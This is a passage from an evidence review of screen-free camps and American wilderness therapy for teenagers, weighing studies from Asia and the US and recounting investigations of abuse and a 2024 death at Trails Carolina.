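NPR's report describes no abuse and nothing worse than missing a phone, which is mildly reassuring. But the girls were still living at the centre when they spoke, and a reporter's visit can't replace an inspection or interviews with former residents. Journalists learned what had happened in Linyi and at Yuzhang through such interviews.

In July 2026 the research service of South Korea's National Assembly warned that children are more likely than adults to become addicted to chatbots, according to Financial News' *Good job, I'm on your side"... AI that hooks children on emotions* (2026). The service described a progression from emotional dependence to distorted thinking, isolation and then physical danger, and asked for new regulations. *2026년 청소년 인터넷·스마트폰 스스로 캠프 멘토 선발* (2026), a call for student mentors for an eight-day camp that same month, describes the intake as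 24 middle-school boys who have trouble controlling their use of media. It doesn't mention AI. A boy who couldn't stop talking to an AI companion would seem to fit the description, but it's unclear whether any Korean centre has admitted a teenager mainly for that reason.

The same document shows that the camp model has moved far from using drill instructors. The organisers wanted eight male mentors, one for every three boys, who were studying subjects such as counselling, psychology and social work. The mentors would live at the camp, look after the boys' safety, run activities and help with group counselling.

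### Japan's nine days, and seven, and two nights

Participants in Japan's nine-day Self-Discovery Camp gave up their devices, received therapy, did outdoor activities and attended a workshop on their relationship with the internet. Sugaya and colleagues report that three months later, participants were spending less time gaming than before the camp, felt more capable of managing themselves and were doing more to give up the habit.

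The timing of that measurement is a strength because the teenagers had been back among their devices for weeks, so the camp's rules can't explain the drop. The rise in confidence is also welcome, given the worry that treating teenagers as addicts might undermine it. But Sugaya and colleagues call the result a demonstration of effectiveness, which is too strong for a study that followed only the people who attended. Some of the improvement could be due to regression to the mean or a change in the school calendar.

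Ohnishi, Umino and colleagues (2026) offer a rare look at the parents in *Secondary benefits of residential treatment camp for parents of adolescents*, a study of a separate camp in Kagawa Prefecture. They questioned 17 mothers and three fathers in July 2024, on the last day of the camp in August, and at a follow-up camp in November. More than half of their children were in elementary school. On the first and last days of the seven-day camp, the parents took their own classes on how change happens in stages and how to talk with their children in ways that support the child's own motivation.

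The parents' median distress score fell from 14.5 to 11.5 while their children were at the camp, but was back up to 13.5 three months later. Their anxiety didn't change significantly at any point. Negative parenting, such as overprotection and inconsistent discipline, didn't change during the camp but declined over the following three months, perhaps because parents were trying out at home what they had learned.

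That second result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it depends heavily on how the scores of 14 parents are summarised. Among those parents, who had scores at both times, the median change was a drop of 5.5 points, yet the median score for the whole group rose from 56 at the start to 57 at follow-up. Both can be true because fewer parents answered the second time and the median of the changes needn't equal the change in the medians.

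Ohnishi and colleagues also asked parents for their views on their children's use of games and the internet. The characteristic words were "protect" and "reduce" in July, "myself" and "decide" in August, and "freedom" in November. Parents may have changed their minds, or they may just have learned the course's vocabulary. According to a companion study of the camp, the children's problematic use fell and their mental health improved. If their parents had also become less harsh by November, that may explain some of the children's progress.

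Most treatment in Japan does not take place in camps. Kitayuguchi, Matsuzaki and colleagues surveyed the country's specialist facilities four times between 2016 and 2023 (*Evolution of specialist treatment of gaming disorder and internet addiction in Japan*, 2025). The number of facilities grew about 4.5-fold, to 127, and the share of prefectures with at least one rose from 36% to 70%. This growth came mainly from clinics responding to families who asked for help, with little push from the government. Of the 81 facilities that answered detailed questions in 2023, 30 offered inpatient treatment. Camps and other specialised programs had become somewhat more common since 2020, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

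Of the 75 clinics that answered, 72 wanted patients to play less and three wanted them to stop. When asked for the most important part of treatment, 62 chose improving and enriching life outside games, and seven chose cutting gaming time. A week without screens can show a teenager what such a life might contain, but by this standard it succeeds only if something from that week continues at home.

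The surveys also show that autism was the most common accompanying diagnosis at 42 of the 81 facilities and the second most common at another 22, with ADHD close behind. That is a difficulty for camps, which depend on living in a group. *Increasing important roles of child and adolescent psychiatrists*, a survey of 159 Japanese child psychiatrists, suggests that autistic patients' social difficulties may make them more resistant to group therapy, which only seven respondents offered. It also contains the best argument for keeping residential care available, which is that many patients are irritable or violent and outpatient visits may not be enough for them.

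Some local authorities have cut the time children spend away from home to almost nothing. The Shizuoka Prefectural Board of Education (2025) advertised a program for about 15 children, from the last two years of elementary school through junior high. It ran over eleven weeks and consisted of a briefing with parents, two weekends with one night away each, and a day of follow-up. Families paid 4,000 to 5,000 yen for each of the three camp sessions. The children got outdoor activities, counselling and CBT, and their parents got classes, all meant to help the children control their own use.

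The gaps between sessions let children try something at home, fail and come back to discuss it, which nine consecutive days can't offer. Whether this works better is an open question. Japan's education ministry plans follow-up surveys of participants in the overnight programs it is funding in fiscal 2026, but its budget for all its work on young people and harmful media, including these programs, is 21 million yen, the same as the year before. The plan mentions generative AI as a topic for parents' events. In July 2026 the Kurihama Medical and Addiction Center (2026), which trains Japanese clinicians and teachers in this field, scheduled a lecture on the threat from social media and generative AI. Neither document describes a camp for people who depend on chatbots.

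### Thailand's comparison of a camp with parent training

The most informative study in the region came from Thailand, because its researchers compared a camp with other conditions. They divided 104 parents and their children, aged 13 to 17, into four groups. Ding and Li (2023) include it among the 17 recent studies of digital addiction treatment they review in *Digital Addiction Intervention for Children and Adolescents*.

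| | No parent training | Eight weeks of parent training |
|---|---|---|
| No camp | Basic education only (30 adolescents) | 24 adolescents |
| Seven-day camp | 24 adolescents | 26 adolescents |

The week-long Siriraj Therapeutic Residential Camp included ten sessions of group CBT, four sessions on media literacy, two workshops, and indoor and outdoor activities meant to build self-esteem and social skills. Its stated goal was a balance between gaming and the rest of life. In the parent training, parents learned why children become absorbed in games, how to set rules and reward children consistently, and how to talk about gaming without a fight. For instance, they practised acknowledging what a child feels before saying what they themselves want. The fourth group got basic information about the problem.

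The researchers scored everyone on the Game Addiction Screening Test one, three and six months after treatment. The groups differed each time (p < 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005), so chance is an unlikely explanation, and all three treated groups did better than the education group. In each treated group, fewer than half of the adolescents still scored as "addicted" or "probably addicted". According to the trial's MedPath registration, *A Comparative Study of Psychosocial Interventions for Internet Gaming Disorder Among Adolescents*, everyone had to score in one of those ranges to enter the study. Regression to the mean would therefore have moved some of them below the cutoff even without treatment, but this also applied to the education group.

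Teenagers who stayed at home near their computers while their parents went to classes did better than those who got basic education, and the advantage lasted six months. So for families like these, a teenager can apparently improve without being taken away from home.

The camp may also have helped, since teenagers who attended it without any parent training did better than the education group too. The two treatments may achieve similar results in different ways, as a camp gives the teenager skills and a break from the game, while parent training changes what happens at home every evening. Ding and Li attribute the training's success mainly to better relationships between parents and children, and they suggest that adolescents may be more willing to change when they see their parents trying to. Professional attention and family expectations could also explain the results. Both treatments involved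 far more time and attention from professionals than basic education did, and families who put in that much effort may expect improvement and report it.

Nor do the results show that the camp and the training work equally well. The study's conclusion is that each beat education, and its groups were too small to tell the two treatments apart unless the gap was very large. With 24 adolescents in each group, the standard error of the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is

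$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{24}+\frac{1}{24}} \approx 0.29$$

For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, that difference had to be about 0.8 standard deviations (2.8 times the standard error), which is a large effect. If the camp was moderately better or worse than parent training, the study would probably not have detected it.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers didn't assign families at random. Parents who can attend eight weeks of classes may have easier jobs or calmer homes than parents who can't, and a teenager who agrees to spend a week without a phone may already want to change. Ding and Li raise the problem of unmeasured family factors. These differences could account for part of the advantage over the education group, and they also make any comparison between the camp and the training less reliable.

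According to its registration, the study also excluded adolescents with autism, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or intellectual disability. This made the study cleaner, but autism is the most common accompanying diagnosis at most of the Japanese clinics in Kitayuguchi's survey, so the results may not apply to the patients those clinics see.

Later Thai research has focused more on training parents than on the camp. *An internet-based parent management training program (Net PAMA) improves parenting outcomes* (2026) randomly assigned parents to an online course, the same course with group meetings, or a waiting list. Parenting improved, but the children were only 6 to 12 and the trial didn't measure gaming, so it supports the claim that training improves parenting but not that better parenting reduces gaming. Good studies of any kind are scarce. *Programs to Reduce Game Addiction Behavior in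 Thai Children and Adolescents*, a review of the country's programs, found only eight that qualified.

### A week of games without screens

In August 2024 a psychiatric hospital in Hunan, China, held a seven-day camp for 12 adolescents aged 11 to 16, all of whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with internet gaming disorder. *Gaming-based program for internet gaming disorder* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the camp. "Gaming-based" here means that staff designed face-to-face therapy exercises to resemble games, and nobody played a video game. In one session the adolescents fought a "boss battle" against the emotions that set off their gaming. In another they pictured their craving as a little monster and practised pausing before they responded to it.

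All 12 finished the week. Their average score on the main gaming scale fell from 50.0 to 28.7, and the share above its high-risk threshold went from two-thirds to zero. Craving fell less, from 4.25 to 2.75 out of 10, and one adolescent's rose slightly. Depression scores improved, but anxiety and social avoidance didn't change significantly.

Scores on the main scale fell by about 2.6 standard deviations of the entry scores, more than three times the conventional threshold for a large effect. An improvement that large is suspicious. Yang and colleagues measured the adolescents on the day they arrived and the day they left, after a week in which gaming was impossible. Some of the questionnaires cover periods much longer than a week, so most of the behaviour in question had already happened by the first day, and honest answers could hardly have changed so much by the seventh. It seems more likely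 that the adolescents had come to see their gaming differently, or wanted to please the counsellors who had been with them all week. The counsellors, who were rating their own work, also reported enormous improvements in the adolescents' behaviour.

Several participants were already getting other treatment, which continued during the camp. A third came from inpatient wards, and four had major depression. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the study can't establish whether the camp's treatment works. They present it as evidence that such a camp is feasible and can run safely for a week.

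It is more useful as evidence about safety. Like Yang Yongxin's unit in Linyi, this was a closed program in a public psychiatric hospital in China. But here both the adolescents and their guardians had to agree, the hospital turned away anyone in acute danger, and staff recorded everything that went wrong. They noted one quarrel, on the third day, which a psychiatrist settled on the spot.

### Safeguards, and the unsettled question of removal

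None of these programs needed pain or fear to get a teenager through a week without a phone. Unlike the abusive Chinese camps, they had an end date everybody knew in advance, and no company earned more by keeping a child longer. Most also taught parents, and several continued after the child went home. The young people in Hunan and at the Self-Discovery Camp had agreed to take part.

It's hard to say which of these features protected the young people. A short stay can't have been enough, since Deng Senshan died within a day of arriving in Nanning. Public ownership wasn't enough in Linyi, and neither was involving the parents, whom Yang Yongxin recruited to his side. The young person's agreement and the absence of punishment look more important, because Linyi most obviously lacked them. Even the better camps could make it hard to complain about staff. In Hunan, each adolescent could make one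 supervised call a night on a counsellor's phone. That is kinder than censoring letters, but complaining about the counsellor would have been just as hard.

These studies can't show whether removal from home helps, because no camp offered removal on its own. *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which gaming symptoms fell equally in an art-therapy camp and an exercise camp. Something common to both camps may have helped, or the participants might have improved anyway, and comparing one camp with another can't show which.

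A fair test would give every teenager the same therapy, activities and classes for parents, and randomly assign who sleeps at the camp and who goes home at night. If sleeping away from home added a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The Thai camp and parent-training groups had 24 each.

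## How strong is the evidence that wilderness therapy works?

Sample size is less of a problem in American research on wilderness therapy than it was in the Thai study. Some American datasets cover thousands of teenagers, and Cramer and Wanner (2022) collected 530 studies of wilderness therapy and related outdoor programs for *Wilderness Therapy Programs*, a report to the Washington State legislature. Researchers still disagree about whether it works. Some report moderate to large benefits, while Cramer and Wanner concluded that nobody could yet estimate the effect. Both conclusions rest largely on the same studies, few of which show how similar teenagers would have fared without the treatment.

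### How a program runs and what it costs

Wilderness therapy combines group living and travel outdoors with some form of counselling. The American industry calls it "outdoor behavioral healthcare". In expedition programs, a small group backpacks through remote country and sets up a new camp every few days or weeks. In others, participants live at one camp and hike from there. They learn to cook, navigate and make fires. In about a fifth of the youth studies that Cramer and Wanner reviewed, participants also spent a day or more alone, usually with staff close by.

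Wilderness therapy programs vary in how much therapy they provide. Of the 48 youth studies, 14 described programs that used an established treatment such as CBT or family therapy, with sessions at least once a week. Another ten described therapy sessions without naming a treatment model. The remaining 24, half of the total, covered programs that employed no licensed therapists, where staff led exercises in reflection, relaxation and goal-setting.

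Kaplan's *There isn't much science supporting wilderness therapy for teens* follows Katherine Gibbons, a 17-year-old who spent just over three months in an Oregon program after a series of alcohol-related emergencies. She lived out of a backpack with a few other girls and slept under a tarp, sometimes in freezing rain. Her therapist came once a week and carried letters to and from her parents. To prevent anyone from running away, staff collected everyone's shoes at night and made her keep calling out her name when she went to the toilet.

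The average wilderness client stays two and a half months, according to the *Evaluation Report* for 2017 to 2023 from the National Association of Therapeutic Schools and Programs (NATSAP), the main trade association for private programs of this kind. Kaplan cites industry estimates that about 80% of clients then move on to a therapeutic boarding school or a residential treatment centre, as Gibbons did, instead of going home. Some parents learn about this step late. One mother first heard the word "aftercare" six or seven weeks into her son's stay.

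A teenager who is doing well a year after leaving a wilderness program may have spent most of that year in another institution, and a follow-up survey can't separate the effects of the two treatments.

The price most often cited comes from a 2017 survey of 28 programs, which Cramer and Wanner convert to 2020 dollars: $558 a day plus a one-time fee of $3,194. Ninety days therefore cost

$$90 \times \$558 + \$3{,}194 = \$53{,}414$$

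Many families also pay a consultant $3,000 to $8,000 to choose the program. Insurers rarely cover the wilderness stage. Gibbons's parents spent more than $182,700 on ten months of treatment, including the boarding school, and had recovered $32,200.

### Screen use is almost absent from the research

Some programs advertise that they treat heavy gamers. Blue Ridge Wilderness' *Who We Help* lists "Gaming and Internet Addictions" among the problems its students often have. It's much harder to find out how many clients programs admit for that reason. Staff at NATSAP's member programs can record up to three reasons for each referral, and the association reports percentages for anxiety, depression, trauma, substance use and several others. It mentions internet and gaming addiction only in a list of reasons staff wrote under "other", and gives no percentage for it.

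The largest independent analysis has the same gap. Harper, Dobud and Magnuson (2024), in *Adolescent Wilderness Therapy*, examined the records of 6,417 clients who attended 16 American programs between 2010 and 2018. Depression and other mood disorders were the most common primary reason for referral, followed by substance use and oppositional behaviour. There was no category for screen use, and "other" accounted for only about 11% of primary reasons. Teenagers sent mainly because of gaming were therefore probably a small minority, though staff may have recorded some under depression or oppositional behaviour. Gibbons had begun to isolate herself as she spent more time on social media, but nobody would have listed social media as the main reason for sending her to Oregon.

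Researchers haven't measured screen use as an outcome, as far as the main reviews show. Cramer and Wanner list outcomes ranging from self-esteem to school performance for the 48 youth studies, but screen use isn't among them. The industry's standard measure, the Youth Outcome Questionnaire, has 64 questions covering emotional distress, physical complaints, relationships, social problems, behaviour and warning signs such as suicidal thoughts, so a boy could score very well when he leaves and still go straight back to gaming all night.

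Research on phone-free camps doesn't fill the gap. *What happens when teens put down their phones?* (de Marco, 2026) reports that a team from UC San Diego Health and Sapien Labs found improved mental well-being among teenagers at one camp. The team questioned them at the beginning and end of camp, so the results can't show what happened after they got their phones back.

The evidence is indirect at best for a family worried about gaming or a chatbot, because it concerns whether wilderness therapy helps distressed teenagers in general.

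### The favourable evidence

The main evidence for wilderness therapy comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. In 2013 Bowen and Neill pooled 197 studies of adventure therapy, a broader category that includes wilderness programs. Participants improved by a *g* of 0.47 in the short term, close to the conventional threshold for a medium effect. People in alternative programs improved by 0.14, and people who got no treatment by 0.08.

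Three years later, Bettmann and colleagues pooled 36 studies covering 2,399 clients of private-pay wilderness programs, who are more like the families considering such programs today. They found medium-sized improvements on all six outcomes, including effect sizes of 0.49 for self-esteem and 0.75 for behaviour. Cramer and Wanner also list three other meta-analyses of wilderness therapy, and the average changes in all five were in the desired direction.

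NATSAP's data look even better. On the Youth Outcome Questionnaire, lower scores are healthier and 47 is the threshold for a clinical problem. Adolescents in wilderness and residential programs averaged 73 on admission and 46 both at discharge and six to twelve months later. Their parents' ratings fell from 97 to 44, then rose to 52. These are big improvements, since a change of 18 points counts as clinically meaningful, but the parents' last average is back above the threshold.

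The longest follow-up is a 2026 study by Bettmann and three colleagues, which the association NATSAP summarises for parents in *Wilderness Therapy Longitudinal Outcomes* (2026). It covers more than 1,000 adolescents who attended wilderness programs, residential centres or therapeutic boarding schools between 2018 and 2022. Parents rated the adolescents at admission, discharge and up to 6.5 years later. Scores improved steeply during treatment and then stayed fairly level, a pattern NATSAP calls "L-shaped". Families that functioned better at admission saw more improvement.

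If most of these teenagers did stay well for years, that would answer the common objection that the benefits disappear once they return home. But regression to the mean would also produce an L shape, because scores would fall to each teenager's usual level and then change little.

The study reports follow-up of "up to 6.5 years", but no teenager admitted in 2020 or later could have been followed for that long by the time it came out in May 2026, so the longest-term results must depend on the earliest clients. NATSAP acknowledges that the study used only parents' reports, that some randomly selected programs declined to take part and that nobody tracked what treatment the teenagers had afterwards. NATSAP's summary mentions no comparison group, response rate or source of funding.

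Low response rates could greatly affect the results. In NATSAP's own evaluation, only 23% of adolescents and 47% of caregivers completed the questionnaire six to twelve months after discharge, and clients who completed more surveys reported more improvement. NATSAP's statistical model adjusts for the number of surveys each person returned, but this can't account for clients who never returned one, and NATSAP doesn't know how many of them there were.

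### Who improved and who got worse

Averages can hide teenagers who get worse. Harper and colleagues looked for them among 3,392 clients who had scores at both admission and discharge, sorting the clients by whether their scores had changed by at least 13 points.

| Score on admission | Improved | Little change | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 or above (2,434 clients) | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Below 47 (958 clients) | 39% | 40% | 21% |

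Regression to the mean tends to lower high scores and raise low ones, so it would produce much of the difference between these rows. But it can't explain everything. On its own, it should have made the second group worsen more often than improve, yet more of that group improved than worsened.

So something else was lowering scores, possibly the treatment. Harper and colleagues mention several other possible causes: the teenagers were three months older, ate nutritious meals, exercised and had no access to drugs. They also probably couldn't leave, and a teenager who hopes to go home has a reason to report feeling better.

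Results also differed by diagnosis. About 70% of clients referred for depression, anxiety or substance use improved. Among the 66 referred for autism, 47% improved and 29% got worse, and 15% of those referred for attention problems got worse. These groups are small (29% of 66 is about 19 people), but autism and ADHD are the diagnoses that most often accompany problem gaming in Japan's specialist clinics, so the overall averages may overstate how much gamers improve.

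### Why Washington State's reviewers gave no estimate

Cramer and Wanner work for the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, which advises the state's legislature on whether programs are worth their cost. The institute normally collects studies of a program, keeps those that can show cause and effect, averages their results and compares the program's benefits with its cost. A study qualifies only if it has a comparison group and adjusts statistically for differences between the groups before treatment.

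The review identified 88 relevant studies, 48 of young people and 40 of adults, and none qualified. Among the youth studies, 37 had no comparison group. The other 11 had one but didn't statistically adjust for initial differences between its members and the wilderness clients. Most of the 48 reported improvements, eight reported mixed results and three found no change. Cramer and Wanner accept that these improvements occurred, but say the studies can't show whether the programs caused them.

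The institute would have accepted a non-randomised study that matched wilderness clients with other teenagers by age, sex, family income, diagnosis and other characteristics. Programs already collect much of this information about their clients, but they don't have it for teenagers who went elsewhere.

### How the same studies support "moderate benefit" and "effect unknown"

Both conclusions start from the observed improvement. They differ over how much of it would have happened anyway, which has to be subtracted before anyone can credit the program:

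$$\text{effect of the program} = \text{observed change} - \text{change without the program}$$

The first number is 0.47, Bowen and Neill's average. The second is uncertain, so the table shows how much of the 0.47 is left under different assumptions. In the last two rows, the expected change comes from the regression formula in the opening section, with a correlation of 0.6 between earlier and later scores.

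| Assumed change without the program | Left for the program |
|---|---|
| None, as a simple before-and-after reading implies | 0.47 |
| 0.08, as in Bowen and Neill's untreated groups | 0.39 |
| 0.20, if clients start half a standard deviation above average | 0.27 |
| 0.40, if clients start one standard deviation above average | 0.07 |

The second row uses a measured figure, which a supporter would prefer, but the untreated people may not have resembled the clients. If they were less distressed or weren't in a crisis, they had less room to improve on their own, and 0.08 underestimates how much teenagers whose parents have just called an ambulance would improve without treatment. Cramer and Wanner also note that four of the five meta-analyses of wilderness therapy mix studies with and without comparison groups, so much of the evidence behind the averages includes no untreated people.

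A sceptic who picks the last row is also guessing, because nobody knows how far above their usual level these clients were when they enrolled. With the same data, the true effect could be close to zero or close to 0.4. More before-and-after studies won't narrow that range, because each measures only the first term of the subtraction. The effect is therefore unknown, which is a poor basis for spending $53,000.

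### What happens when reviewers require a comparison group

*The effectiveness of wilderness and adventure therapy programmes* (Mohan, Gaffney and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Youth Endowment Fund, covered programs for young people who had offended or were at risk of offending. Its standard was less strict than Washington's, and it included effectiveness studies if they had a comparison group. It found 46, nine of them randomised trials.

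Across 17 studies of offending, the average odds ratio was 1.15, meaning the odds of a good outcome were 15% higher with the program than without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 2.00, so the data are compatible with anything from a 34% reduction in those odds to a doubling. The odds ratios for reoffending (1.26) and violence (1.13) were also too uncertain to rule out no effect. Mohan and colleagues had low confidence in 16 of the 17 offending studies and high confidence in none.

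The results for self-esteem were better, with an odds ratio of 2.05 and a confidence interval that excluded 1, though the reviewers again had low confidence in every study. They also concluded that gains were unlikely to last after the program ended. NATSAP's follow-ups suggest that gains do last, but they track different young people and have no comparison group.

The review describes some results more favorably in its text than in its table of findings. Its plain-language summary reports "small positive impacts on offending", but the table describes the same effect as statistically insignificant. For mental health, a bullet point reports a large and significant effect, but the table gives an interval of 0.98 to 6.05, which just includes no effect.

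### The comparison study that programs cite

*The effectiveness of outdoor behavioral healthcare with struggling adolescents* (DeMille, Tucker and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known controlled study of private wilderness therapy. According to Kaplan, it compared 60 clients of RedCliff Ascent, a program in Utah, with 60 adolescents who received "treatment as usual", described as one to five hours of individual and family therapy. Parents reported better outcomes in the wilderness group, and Harper and colleagues note that the advantage remained a year after discharge.

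The study improves on before-and-after research, but its two groups got very different amounts of care. Alan Kazdin, a Yale psychologist who reviewed the study for Kaplan, pointed out that wilderness programs use many ordinary therapeutic methods, which might have worked just as well indoors. He wanted a comparison that isolated the effect of the wilderness. Dobud and Harper had looked for such comparisons in a 2018 review and found small differences or none between outdoor therapies and similar indoor ones.

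The choice of clients may also have made the program look more effective than it was. *Does Caregiver Engagement Predict Outcomes of Adolescent Wilderness Therapy?* summarises what seems to be the same study and reports that the wilderness group included only adolescents who returned home afterwards. If about 80% of clients normally go on to further residential care, those who went home were a minority, and quite possibly the ones who had responded best.

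In a second study, Michael Gass of the University of New Hampshire and his colleagues combined this result with data on costs and completion rates to argue that wilderness therapy was good value. The university reported their work under the headline *UNH Research Finds Wilderness Therapy More Effective and Less Expensive* (2019), which relies on two different comparisons. Wilderness therapy was judged more effective than a few hours of outpatient therapy, which would probably cost less than three months in the wilderness. Kaplan found that the cost comparison instead used the average price of ten other NATSAP programs, most of which are residential centres or boarding schools that cost as much as wilderness therapy or more.

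Gass's team also reported that 94% of wilderness clients completed treatment, which contributed to a claim that outcomes were "424%" better than usual care. Harper and colleagues object that many of these clients hadn't come voluntarily and weren't allowed to leave. A high completion rate in outpatient care suggests that clients find the treatment worthwhile, but it doesn't suggest this in a program that takes away clients' shoes at night to keep them from leaving.

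### The industry's part in the research

DeMille was RedCliff Ascent's executive director when he led the study of its clients. He and a colleague at the company disclosed their roles there and did not help analyse the data, but both contributed to the study in other ways.

Such ties are normal in this field. The main research centre, which Gass heads at New Hampshire, grew out of program owners' efforts to restore the industry's reputation after a series of scandals. Kaplan found that all seven of its researchers had worked in the industry or had strong ties to it, and that the wilderness programs' trade council had given the team at least $1 million since 1999. The council and NATSAP paid part of Gass's salary. Trade groups also founded and help fund two of the journals that publish much of this research.

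The research has commercial uses. A company that appeals insurers' refusals to pay for wilderness therapy sends the insurers packets of studies, and Gass adapts the list of studies to each insurer's argument. In a 2019 letter that the company sent to the insurer Cigna, he wrote that the treatment was "safer, more effective, and less expensive" than usual care. NATSAP has offered a marketing logo to programs that contribute data.

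Industry representatives told Kaplan that they pay for the research because nobody else will, which seems to be largely true. Gass disclosed his funding and said he had tried to keep the centre independent. Industry money also doesn't make the data false. Harper and colleagues, who had no outside funding, used the same centre's records to show how many clients deteriorated. The funding probably affects which questions get asked more than it affects the accuracy of the data. Programs had collected admission and discharge scores for years, but Harper and colleagues knew of only one earlier study in outdoor therapy that had reported how many clients got worse.

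### Would a randomised trial be possible?

Gass told Kaplan that the trade council had decided against randomised trials because they would mean withholding treatment from children who needed it. NATSAP's evaluation raises the same difficulty but encourages members to consider newer designs that avoid it.

Kazdin found the argument unconvincing because researchers have run such trials for cancer and HIV. A trial also needn't leave anyone untreated, since it could assign some teenagers to wilderness therapy and others to an intensive treatment at home. One such home treatment, multisystemic therapy, has been tested in 26 randomised trials with adolescents who had serious problems.

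Many clients also may not need immediate wilderness treatment. In Harper's data, 29% of those who completed the questionnaire on admission scored below the clinical threshold. Some may have understated their problems, since parents in NATSAP's data rate their children as far more unwell than the children rate themselves. Still, giving these teenagers weekly therapy near home first would hardly be neglectful.

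Experts told Kaplan that no randomised trial of wilderness therapy existed. Mohan and colleagues found nine randomised trials, but these cover a wider range of programs, including adventure activities in local parks or indoors, so the experts may be right about private wilderness treatment. Still, the trials show that researchers can randomly assign troubled young people to similar programs.

The practical obstacles to a randomized trial look harder than the ethical ones. Many of the families Kaplan interviewed sent their child away within days or weeks of first calling a consultant. Parents who fear their child will die, and who can pay for a program, are unlikely to accept random assignment. Programs can also fill their places without a trial, and John Weisz, a Harvard psychologist, told Kaplan they have no financial incentive to run one.

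A trial could instead recruit families who can't afford wilderness therapy and offer half of them a free place, so nobody would lose a treatment they would otherwise have had. Detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 teenagers in each group. The wilderness places alone would cost around $9.3 million. That is what 175 families already pay for 90 days of treatment, even though nobody has measured its effect.

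## How were young people harmed in American programs, and why does abuse recur?

The dangers of American programs are measured almost as poorly as their benefits. Most of the evidence comes from government investigations of camps, boarding schools and treatment centres for "troubled" teenagers, and little of it concerns gaming. But parents worried about gaming choose from many of the same programs, and a teenager sent to one because of chatbot use would live in the same conditions under the same staff.

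### What federal investigators found

*Residential Treatment Programs* (2007), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes thousands of allegations of abuse at wilderness programs, boot camps and academies between 1990 and 2007. GAO drew the allegations from state records, court cases and websites, and did not try to verify them. It couldn't give a firmer total because it found no organization that collected national data. In 2005 alone, 33 states reported a total of 1,619 staff members involved in abuse.

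The closed cases are much better evidence, because investigators could read the police reports, autopsies and state files. GAO examined ten deaths in 2007 and presented eight more cases to Congress in April 2008, four of them deaths (Kutz, 2008, *Residential Programs*). The table shows five of the deaths.

| Date | Who died | What staff saw or heard | What staff did | Cause of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
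| May 1990 | Girl, 15 | Two days of blurred vision, stumbling and vomiting water | Assumed she was faking to get out of the program | Dehydration |
| March 1998 | Boy, 16 | Several weeks of chest pain and trouble breathing | A nurse told him it was "in your head"; others made him do push-ups and carry cinder blocks | Infected fluid in the chest |
| September 2000 | Boy, 15 | Refusal to return to the campsite | Held him face down in the dirt for 45 minutes | Severed artery in the neck |
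| July 2002 | Boy, 14 | Heavy breathing and moaning on a hike, then fainting | One hid behind a tree for ten minutes to see if he was faking | Overheating |
| February 2006 | Boy, 16 | He said he couldn't breathe | Three of them had been holding him face down for ten minutes | Abnormal heartbeat |

In four of these cases, the teenager showed or described symptoms before dying. The brochure for the girl's program had described its staff as "highly trained survival experts". After she died, her body lay in the road for 18 hours.

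GAO chose these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often that happens. In *Residential Facilities*, Brown (2008) surveyed state agencies for GAO to find out. In 2006, 49 states investigated complaints of mistreatment and 28 reported at least one death, most often from accidents or suicide. Federal data for 2005 listed 1,503 incidents of mistreatment by staff in 34 states. Neglect made up 44%, physical abuse 24% and sexual abuse 9%.

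It is tempting to turn this into a rate. Federal money supported just over 200,000 young people in such facilities in 2004, which gives

$$\frac{1{,}503}{200{,}000} \approx 0.75\%$$

or about one incident for every 133 residents. The real figure is probably higher, perhaps much higher. Some states didn't report incidents from residential facilities at all, and 37 didn't consistently record whether the abuser was an employee, a parent or someone else. Many had no legal authority to collect data from purely private facilities, and nobody knows how many children parents had placed in those. An incident also enters the data only if somebody reports it, which is hard for a child whose letters go through the staff.

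### A death at Trails Carolina

On 2 February 2024, two men brought a 12-year-old boy from New York to Trails Carolina, a wilderness program in Lake Toxaway, North Carolina, and he was dead by the next morning. His family had asked for the placement, and he had a history of anxiety, ADHD and migraines. True Crime News' *12-year-old's death at North Carolina camp for 'troubled teens' ruled a homicide* (2024), which relies on the sheriff's account, says he stayed in a cabin with other young people and four adult staff.

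The program had him sleep in a bivy, a small waterproof enclosure that campers use instead of a tent. Yan, Shukla and Riess, in *A 12-year-old suffocated to death at camp after he was confined*, draw on the autopsy report to describe how staff set it up. The bivy, with a mat and sleeping bag inside, lay on a thick plastic sheet folded up at the sides like a canoe. Staff secured the opening with an alarm that would wake them if he tried to get out. Bivies usually have a breathable inner layer and a rainproof outer one. The mesh inner door on this one was torn, so staff fastened the outer door instead. Bivy makers commonly warn against closing the outer layer completely because doing so can restrict breathing. According to the autopsy report, anyone could find this warning with a basic web search.

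Associated Press' *No involuntary manslaughter charges in boy's death at nature therapy camp* (2024) gives a counsellor's account of the night. The boy refused dinner and was "loud and irate", then calmed down and ate some snacks. Around midnight he had a panic attack. At some point he left the bivy to sleep outside it, and the counsellors woke him and made him get back in. One of them noticed him moving inside and, shortly afterwards, lying still. Staff checked on him at 3:00 and 6:00 a.m. but couldn't see him through the closed outer door. At 7:45 they found him stiff and cold. His feet were near the opening, so the waterproof fabric could have fallen onto his face.

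The medical examiner concluded that the boy had died of "asphyxia due to smothering" and classified the death as a homicide. In an autopsy report, "homicide" means that other people's actions caused the death, whether or not they committed a crime. In November 2024 the district attorney, Andrew Murray, declined to charge anyone with involuntary manslaughter because he saw too little evidence of criminal intent or recklessness. Murray said the counsellors had understood that the boy was agitated about having to sleep in the bivy but hadn't thought he was in medical distress. Nobody else in the cabin reported hearing him in distress.

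The state's health department acted faster than the prosecutor. On 12 February it ordered Trails to stop admitting children and to stop using bivies for any purpose, and within days it announced it was removing every child from the program. Inspectors from the North Carolina Division of Health Service Regulation (2024) reviewed medication records in a survey completed on 21 March. A week later the department suspended admissions again, citing violations of the rules on medication, incident response and protecting clients from harm. In May it began the process of revoking the program's licence, which it later revoked, and the landowner put the site up for sale.

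Five days after the death, Trails said that two investigations, its own and one by outside experts, had found no evidence of poor supervision or unsafe conditions. That is very hard to believe, because that night staff had closed the child behind a door they couldn't see through.

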